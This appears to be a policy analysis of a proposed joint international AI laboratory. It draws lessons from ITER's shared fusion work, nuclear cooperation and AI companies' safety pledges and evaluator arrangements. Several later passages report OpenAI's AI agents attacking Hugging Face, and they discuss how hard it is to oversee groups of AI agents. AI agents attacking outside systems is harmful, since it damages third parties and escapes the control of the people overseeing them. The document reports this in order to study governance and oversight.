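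Nuclear suppliers can also punish a state that cheats. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others would have had trouble keeping their reactors running under sanctions. A joint laboratory would have similar influence if its members had to keep coming back for compute or queries to its model. It would have much less influence over a member that already held the weights, because it could withhold future versions but not take back the current one.

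Even then, the other members would have to agree to act. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, when the IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some technical projects in Iran, developing countries protested that this threatened their rights to peaceful technology. Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and others complained in board discussions that the programme was becoming a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might help spread weapons. Members of a joint AI laboratory would probably have the same argument, and a state under suspicion could continue its activities in the meantime.

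### What cover would look like in AI

Some signs of cover would be fairly easy to recognise. A government might refuse an inspection of its national lab by arguing that it had already joined the international one. It might import chips under an exemption for the joint laboratory and install them in a national data centre, or list a national training run as part of its contribution. Leaked documents in which officials gave these advantages as their reason for joining would be stronger evidence.

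To show that membership gives cover to a national programme, there would need to be evidence that someone dropped an objection because of the membership, for example a regulator that exempted a company or a rival that stopped asking for inspections. Growth in a member's national lab would not be enough, because governments that join a coexistence design have said openly that they will keep their own labs, and those labs may grow for ordinary commercial reasons.

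No joint laboratory trains frontier models yet, so no government has had the chance to use membership in one as cover for its national programme. The closest existing parallel is the voluntary promises AI companies make. Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have committed to opening their models to selected researchers for safety tests, and that it is unclear how much this will mean without regulation. A company could cite such a promise when arguing against stricter rules, much as a government could cite its membership. But a weak promise is evidence of cover only if the company uses it to avoid a restraint it would otherwise have faced.

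## ITER beside national and private fusion programmes

The governments that founded ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, wanted it to strengthen their national programmes, an effect that critics of a joint AI laboratory call leakage. ITER's history therefore shows what members do when a joint project openly prepares them to continue on their own.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, heated to more than 100 million degrees. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets keep the hot fuel, or plasma, away from the walls. According to US ITER (2026), the American office for the project, ITER is meant to produce up to 500 megawatts of fusion power for hundreds of seconds, ten times the power that heats the plasma. It will not generate electricity,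 so a power station would have to come later.

Seven members signed ITER's founding agreement in November 2006: the European Union (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU pays 45.5% of the construction costs and the others pay 9.1% each, according to *Nuclear fusion*, Evroux's 2026 briefing for the European Parliament. Russia has remained a member despite EU sanctions, and the EU faces a dilemma over relying on Russian expertise and technology, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026).

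### Paying in components

ITER's members make nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Each member's Domestic Agency places the contracts with industry. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, says that making these parts prepares each member's scientists and companies for the next step, a prototype power reactor.

European companies made five of the nine sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, and South Korean companies made the other four. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last European sector was complete by October 2026. The head of Walter Tosto, one of the manufacturers, said his company would keep the skills it had gained (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*). A single manufacturer might have finished all nine sectors sooner,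 but then only one member would have learned to make them.

The agreement also fixes how much credit a member gets for each part, regardless of what the part actually costs, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the EU's Domestic Agency. If a part is worth 100 units of credit and Europe's contractors spend the equivalent of 150 on it, Europe still gets 100 and pays the difference itself. Each member therefore has a reason to control its own costs. But if one member delivers late, the others also pay for the time they spend waiting.

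### Rules on inventions and trade secrets

The 2006 ITER agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has different rules for inventions members make while working on the project and for knowledge they already had.

| What the owner has | Other members' public fusion research | Other members' commercial fusion |
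|---|---|---|
| Inventions made for ITER | Free, permanent licence | Licence on terms as good as any outsider gets |
| Earlier inventions that ITER's parts need | Free, permanent licence | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part on reasonable terms |
| Earlier trade secrets that ITER's parts need | Owner must try to sell a licence or the part | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part on reasonable terms |

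The ITER Organization may use the trade secrets without charge, but only to build, run and repair the machine. It owns its staff's inventions and licenses them free to all members for research. Members and contractors record inventions in a shared database, which specialists from the Domestic Agencies meet every year to discuss, according to *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016).

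A Japanese company building a vacuum vessel could therefore license anything the Europeans had invented for ITER, but it might have to pay for the welding methods they already had. Under similar rules, a national AI lab could use its best training methods to help the joint laboratory without giving them to the other members' labs for free. Such rules might persuade companies to take part, but they would also preserve the advantages the joint laboratory was supposed to reduce.

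Two other clauses would matter for AI. One allows members to use ITER technology only for peaceful purposes, but does not restrict what they develop independently. The other says that no member has to transfer anything its own export controls forbid. With a clause like the second, the United States could join an AI laboratory and still refuse to send China its best chips.

Any ITER member except the EU may leave after ten years. It still owes its full contribution to construction, but it keeps the licences it has received.

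### What members are building at home

Japan and the EU built JT-60SA, now the largest working tokamak, at Naka in Japan under a separate agreement. It first produced plasma in late 2023 and then closed for about two years of upgrades. OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning* reports that the next experiments should start at the end of 2026 and last about six months, with ITER's experts taking part. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* does not count JT-60SA as a competitor to ITER, because it is meant to help scientists run ITER and design later power stations.

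Other projects are less closely tied to ITER. China has run its own superconducting tokamak, EAST, since 2006 and is building another, BEST, in the same city. South Korea has run its own, KSTAR, since 2008. India has smaller research tokamaks, and Russia is building a tokamak to test reactor technologies.

| State | ITER member? | Plan at home | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Net fusion power and electricity | Around 2030 |
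| EU | Yes, as host | First fusion power on a grid | 2034 |
| South Korea | Yes | Demonstration reactor | 2035 |
| Japan | Yes | National strategy to develop fusion | 2030s |
| Russia | Yes | Tokamak with reactor technologies | 2030s |
| United States | Yes | Public research and partnerships with companies | No single date |
| India | Yes | Research tokamaks | No near-term date |
| Britain | No, since leaving Euratom in 2020 | STEP, a prototype power station | 2040 |

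The Chinese target comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the European one from a European Commission proposal. Both are ambitions for technology that nobody has yet made work.

ITER can be a small part of a member's fusion programme. Based on Evroux's figures, the US federal government spent the equivalent of €1.27 billion on fusion in 2025, of which about €143 million, or 11%, was its ITER contribution. Nearly half of the total went to inertial confinement, in which lasers compress a small pellet of fuel. This approach also has military uses because it recreates some of the conditions inside a nuclear weapon.

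Britain belonged to ITER through the EU, so it left for reasons unrelated to fusion. In 2023 it decided to follow its own fusion strategy instead of rejoining the Euratom programme. Switzerland also dropped out in 2020 but returned in 2026.

### Dates and costs

When the members signed the ITER agreement, they expected to spend roughly €5 billion building it and to switch it on in the later 2010s. They have since replaced the schedule several times.

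| Stage | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-power test | 2034, with 27 months of research |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

The first row exaggerates the delay, because ITER dropped the low-power test and will start with a more complete machine. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called the test "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The date for using deuterium-tritium fuel is a better measure of the delay, and it slipped by four years.

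Costs are harder to compare because members pay for most parts at home and do not all publish what they spend. In 2010 the EU expected its share of construction to cost €6.6 billion. *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (Research Professional News, 2018), citing the EU's auditors, reports that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, by 2018. The 2024 plan added another €5 billion. Evroux puts the current estimate for all construction at €18 billion to €22 billion.

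Work has gone better since ITER revised its schedule. In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of nine modules, each a vessel sector with its magnets and heat shield, almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). They expect to install the last in mid-2027. But the revised schedule is only two years old, and most of the time it added is still to come.

Private companies hope to be much faster than ITER. Evroux, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that global private investment in fusion reached €8.6 billion in 2025. American companies account for 53% of it, Chinese companies for 34% and EU companies for 5%. In an industry survey, 70% of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035, and 89% by the end of the 2030s (Congressional Research Service's *ITER*). Most of them therefore expect fusion to supply a grid before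 ITER uses its intended fuel.

Companies that need investors have an incentive to be optimistic, and they disagree about how soon a fusion plant could make money. As of March 2026, only the National Ignition Facility, an American government laboratory that uses lasers, had run an experiment that released more energy than it put into the fuel. It did this in 2022.

### Whether ITER led members to build their own reactors

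ITER's members all agreed that it should prepare them to build reactors, and none asked it to restrain their national programmes, so their national plans are not evidence that it failed. The question for AI is whether a joint project makes national programmes faster than they would be without it.

Russia offers the clearest evidence that work for ITER can strengthen a member's own fusion industry. Alexei Likhachev, who runs the state nuclear company Rosatom, says this work restored the country's superconductor industry (Юрьева, *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*). The industry has since made a magnet coil for ITER, the largest superconducting system ever built in Russia. Tokamaks need such magnets. Likhachev has an interest in presenting membership as a success, but ITER's founders did intend members to gain in this way. In the United States, more than 800 companies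 have worked on ITER.

However, several members had strong fusion programmes before ITER existed. China and South Korea started building their own tokamaks, EAST and KSTAR, years before they signed the ITER agreement. Britain has continued developing its own fusion power station since leaving ITER, which suggests that a national programme does not need membership, although British engineers had already spent years on joint work. As with nuclear cooperation, the most ambitious countries may have been the most likely to join.

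ITER probably helped members most with skills they lacked and could learn only by making something. A joint AI laboratory could have the same effect if each member were responsible for one part of the work. The member that ran the training would learn more about building frontier models than the member that provided the buildings, even if both had equal rights to the result. Members would therefore compete for the jobs they could learn the most from, or try to repeat them all at home.

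### What a late project can still influence

ITER was supposed to come before the first power reactors so that their designers could learn from it. A government that waited for ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039 and then took ten years to design and build a plant would open it in 2049. Every dated plan in the table of national programmes is earlier than that. The EU, which pays the most for ITER, hopes to put fusion power on the grid in the same year that ITER begins its research.

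ITER's delays explain only part of this. Even under the 2016 plan, deuterium-tritium experiments would not have started until 2035, too late for most of the surveyed companies. Some also had a new technology to exploit. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, uses stronger superconducting magnets to build smaller and cheaper tokamaks, as POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* describes. The company would probably have gone ahead even if ITER had been on time. A joint AI laboratory with a slow schedule could likewise lose its influence on the pace of AI development even if it met its deadlines.

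ITER can still help faster developers. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) describes efforts to pass on knowledge to private fusion companies. The French nuclear safety authority has also agreed not to apply ordinary pressure-equipment rules to ITER's vacuum vessel, and the members hope this decision will lead to more suitable rules for later reactors. Companies have good reason to accept this help because it saves them work, but they have less reason to wait for ITER's results, and the members have given ITER no power to make companies wait.

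If many fusion companies miss their target dates, as ITER has, ITER's results may become valuable again. The results of a joint AI laboratory that fell behind might also regain their value if national labs were delayed, but meanwhile those labs would decide how quickly to develop AI.

### How much of the delay came from sharing control

Becoulet, a senior ITER official, lists late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Only some of these have much to do with ITER having seven members. Fusion for Energy estimates that inflation from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €224 million in 2008 prices to its costs, a small part of the total increase.

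Joint control probably harmed ITER most by dividing the work. Two sets of manufacturers made sectors that had to fit together, and workers then spent three years correcting the edges before they could weld the sectors, according to 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The last sector took 16 years to make. But each module weighs about 1,100 tonnes and has to fit to within millimetres, so a single manufacturer could also have had serious trouble.

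The unanimity rule may have made it harder to admit that the plans were unrealistic. All seven members have to approve the total budget and any change in how they share the costs, and none of them wants to tell its parliament that the price has gone up. The agreement runs for 35 years from 2007, and the members can extend it by at most ten, to 2052. The new schedule ends in 2059, so all of them will also have to ratify an amendment or make a new agreement.

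Some of the bad management was European. In 2014, the EU's auditors found that the project still had no contract system to limit overruns and penalise contractors for them, four years after a review called for one (Research Professional News' *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase* (2014)). National projects can also fail to set up such a system.

Fusion projects run by one government can also be late, as the National Ignition Facility was when it achieved ignition ten years after its 2012 target. ITER has made its recent progress with the same members and voting rules it had during its earlier delays. Joint governance therefore seems to have slowed a very difficult project, though the physics and unusual machinery would have caused long delays anyway.

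An AI laboratory could avoid some of ITER's problems by buying standard chips and putting one team in charge of training. But members who wanted work for their own industries might still insist on several data centres and suppliers. The laboratory would then have some of the same problems, even though similar machines had been built before.

### Smaller prizes and shorter lives

Countries that build fusion power stations after the first one will still be able to sell electricity. Evroux cites modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which fusion supplies 38% to 50% of the world's electricity by 2100 under the most optimistic assumptions. Even that would leave room for many suppliers and give latecomers decades to catch up. As in space, the advantage of coming first is smaller than the one governments expect from AI, which makes know-how easier to share.

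Delay would also harm a joint AI laboratory more than it has harmed ITER. ITER's planned first operation has slipped by nine years since 2016, but the machine is still worth finishing because nobody has built another like it. A frontier model usually has a stronger successor within months. If a joint laboratory finished its model a year late, its members would probably already have better ones from their national labs.

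## Whether a joint laboratory's safety norms reach national labs

A joint laboratory whose models were a year out of date could still make the race safer if national labs copied its safety practices. It could publish safety methods for anyone to use and design tests for every developer to run. Its staff could take careful habits to their next jobs, or examine the national labs' models and report what they found. The founders could also require states to accept safety rules before joining.

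In each case, a national lab's managers would have to decide whether to follow the joint laboratory's norms. Under race pressure, their decision would depend mainly on how much time or compute a practice took, and whether their rivals gave up as much.

### Free methods and shared tests

A safety method that also makes a model more reliable should spread easily, because customers want reliable models. But according to Chatham House, supporters of a joint laboratory think companies will invest too little in robustness benchmarks, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful biases. A company that pays for such a tool shares the benefit with its rivals, so a public laboratory has a good reason to build it.

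But labs may respond to better safety methods by racing harder. In Gan's model, methods that make safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept half their compute in capability research. Instead, the labs raise that share to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Free methods would still be worth having, even though they would speed up the race.

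Companies have also accepted tests that outsiders designed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it had outside groups assess the model. One measure they used, from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, was how long a task a model can finish. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American government testers found security weaknesses in one of the company's products.

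These tests helped the companies improve products they were selling anyway. A shared test would be harder to accept if a bad result meant delaying a release while a rival went ahead.

### Staff who move on

Engineers returning to national labs from a joint laboratory would bring its safety practices with them, but also its training methods, and the spread of those methods would count as leakage. A national lab in a hurry would probably adopt the training methods first. An engineer who had learned to spend a month testing a model couldn't do that at a lab that allowed only a week.

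Sharing safety information across organisations can also be risky for the people who do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR staff helped investigate. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had been close to that investigation. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. Whether or not OpenAI was right, its remaining researchers may now tell outsiders less.

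### What a safety laboratory could see

A joint laboratory that did only safety research would probably not have the most capable models. Chatham House points out that the laboratory would depend on companies to share details of their data, model designs and engineering, which they prefer to keep secret. Aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements, but AI companies would have no such duty unless governments created one.

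Even if companies published their safety findings, the laboratory would learn of them late. Chatham House thinks this could deter good researchers, who might not want to work "behind the curve". Those who did join would leave the companies where the risks arise, and might notice fewer of them from outside. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raised the problem of access in 2023, along with the question of whether moving safety researchers away from frontier labs was worthwhile.

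An international laboratory would have some advantages over a company's own safety team. It could compare models from several developers, and its legal status and government funding could protect it from political pressure. But Chatham House warns that large technology companies might come to dominate the laboratory because they have more money and expertise.

The laboratory could address some of these problems by posting its researchers inside national labs. Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, so this is no longer far-fetched. But a laboratory that belonged to rival states would find it much harder to place its staff, since the American government would be unlikely to want Chinese researchers inside OpenAI.

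How long outsiders need with a model also matters to a company in a race. In June 2026, Trump signed an order to request a month's access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version (Fortune, 2026).

Under Gan's contest formula, if one of three equal labs waits and finishes a month after the others, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 32%. If it finishes three months late, its chance falls to 29%. If all three wait equally long, their chances stay the same. These figures probably overstate how much giving outsiders access would hurt a lab's chances, because a company can work on its next model while outsiders examine the current one.

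### Leading by example

Supporters may hope that a joint laboratory would slow national labs by moving slowly itself. Gan tests a similar idea by holding one of three labs to a lower share of capability research while the other two act in their own interest.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Probability of catastrophe | The same, if a rule held all three labs to that share |
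|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Restraint by one lab achieves less than a third as much as a common rule would. On Gan's growth curve, a lab that alone limited capability research to 5% of its compute would also finish about 14 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from one in three to about one in seven.

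The rivals might not slow down at all. When one lab holds back, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a head start adds more to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is closer to one-half, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's ordinary business, where N is the number of labs.

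With three labs, the threshold is three, which equals the prize Gan assumes, so a small cut changes nothing. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight, so if a joint laboratory joined three national labs as an equal competitor and then slowed slightly to set an example, the national labs would speed up, provided they had compute left to move into research.

### Safety spending and the White House accord

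A joint laboratory might instead persuade every lab to do more safety research. In Gan's model, if all three labs raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute and capability research from 50% to 75%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%.

Part of the reason is that safety research has diminishing returns. In the model, five times as much compute makes labs learn about safety only 1.6 times as fast. The labs also race harder, because another month of delay reduces the danger less once they know more about safety, while a head start is worth as much as before. They stop at 75% only because they have no compute left. Interpolating between Gan's results for better methods gives a probability of about 46% if the labs had stayed at 50%, so faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the gain.

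In Gan's model, labs can take all this compute from their customers because serving customers earns them no income during the takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably take less.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of protection:

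- controls that monitor dangerous capabilities and stop models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Even with much more safety spending, risk would remain far above the 4.1% that the model gives for the same spending under a common rule on speed. Turning the accord into law would not change this unless the law also limited speed. Gan's model can't be used to judge whether the audits will catch dangerous behaviour that companies would otherwise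 miss.

### Rules as the price of entry

Joint laboratories could try to impose such a limit by admitting only states whose national labs obeyed it. A rule that binds every serious competitor does not make any of them fall behind in the race, so each has less reason to resist it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the question of how governments could reward states for joining such arrangements, and access to the laboratory's compute and models is one obvious reward. But the states with the best national labs would need that access least.

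The joint laboratory's members would be governments, but most of the labs are companies, so each government would have to impose the rule through its own law. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could breach competition law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that even the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI. A treaty and national laws could reduce the companies' legal risk, but a state that wanted to win the race would have little reason to adopt them.

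### How scaling policies spread, and what gave way

AI companies have copied safety policies from one another without any joint laboratory. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies agreed to define which risks they would consider intolerable.

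OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a small organisation that built no frontier models, with first proposing such policies. METR therefore helped to shape how the largest developers described their safety work, which is encouraging for a joint laboratory that trails the frontier.

The companies copied the practice of naming dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them. This was fairly easy because each could set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had reached them. The promise to pause was much harder to keep. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

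Gan's results suggest why. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, and this matters most when they are close. Under the new condition, a strong joint laboratory could also weaken the norm it was meant to spread. If the laboratory were only a few months behind Anthropic, Anthropic might no longer have the lead it had set as a condition for pausing.

### What happened to the evaluator pledge

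On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems. He wanted all frontier companies to grant such access so that outsiders could check whether the companies followed their own safety practices (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI "will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026).

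Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out the promise very differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the source for the details of Anthropic's arrangement, and thezvi is the main source for OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with more limited roles for other groups | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
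| Duration | Permanent, according to the pledge | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, with redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

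OpenAI copied the idea of letting outside assessors in, but didn't give them employee-like access. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises both limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

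OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. Some of the caution comes from the need to protect trade secrets, which are worth more when the race is closer. Before Anthropic's agreement with METR, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks.

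The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, which requires an outside evaluator but not employee-like access. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A joint laboratory's charter could have the same effect if it set a weak standard that companies could cite when asked for more.

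These examples may not show one company's norm spreading to another. Altman made his pledge after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, so OpenAI might have invited evaluators anyway. The companies that copied these policies also mostly face the same customers, journalists and government. Chinese labs would have less reason to care about Anthropic's example, and Amodei himself says that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

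### Red lines and inspectors first

Some critics of a joint laboratory would start instead with an international agreement on red lines, limits that no developer may cross. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would then check that states and companies kept to them. Politicians and scientists launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, Gizmodo reported.

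These critics think AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. They expect that in practice governments would fund a catch-up laboratory two or three generations behind the frontier, which would do little for safety. A project that merged the leading companies and paused everyone else could do much more, but they consider it unrealistic. Red lines at least already have some support, including the companies' promises in Seoul. The critics also argue that political agreement usually comes before technical details, as when the European Union passed its AI Act before defining every threshold.

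Gan's figures give some support to enforcement. A common rule on research shares lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6% with today's safety methods, whereas without a rule, even methods that are 25% better lower it only to 66%. But most red lines would forbid particular capabilities or uses rather than limit speed, so labs could still race each other until they reached those limits.

The history is also more mixed than the critics suggest. States founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Research and regulation overlapped in efforts to protect the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states mainly to research and sharing information, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the nuclear comparison altogether because they think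 AI and nuclear technology are too different.

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that research can start before inspectors are in place and need not replace them. In a paper for Lawfare, Frazier describes a cycle in which research on risks leads to recommendations, regulators put them into effect, and the regulation funds research on the remaining questions. He thinks an international body is best placed to do the research. Chatham House likewise sees a joint laboratory as an addition to regulation.

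The Hugging Face investigation shows why inspectors would need this research. The three outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that good ways to oversee groups of AI agents working together were lacking, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Inspectors would have to solve that problem to check a red line on how AI agents behave, though not to count chips.

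The harder conflict between a joint laboratory and a new inspectorate may be over staff. METR has six staff at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If the laboratory hired a few dozen researchers with that kind of experience, the inspectorate might struggle to recruit enough staff unless the laboratory agreed to lend it some of those researchers.
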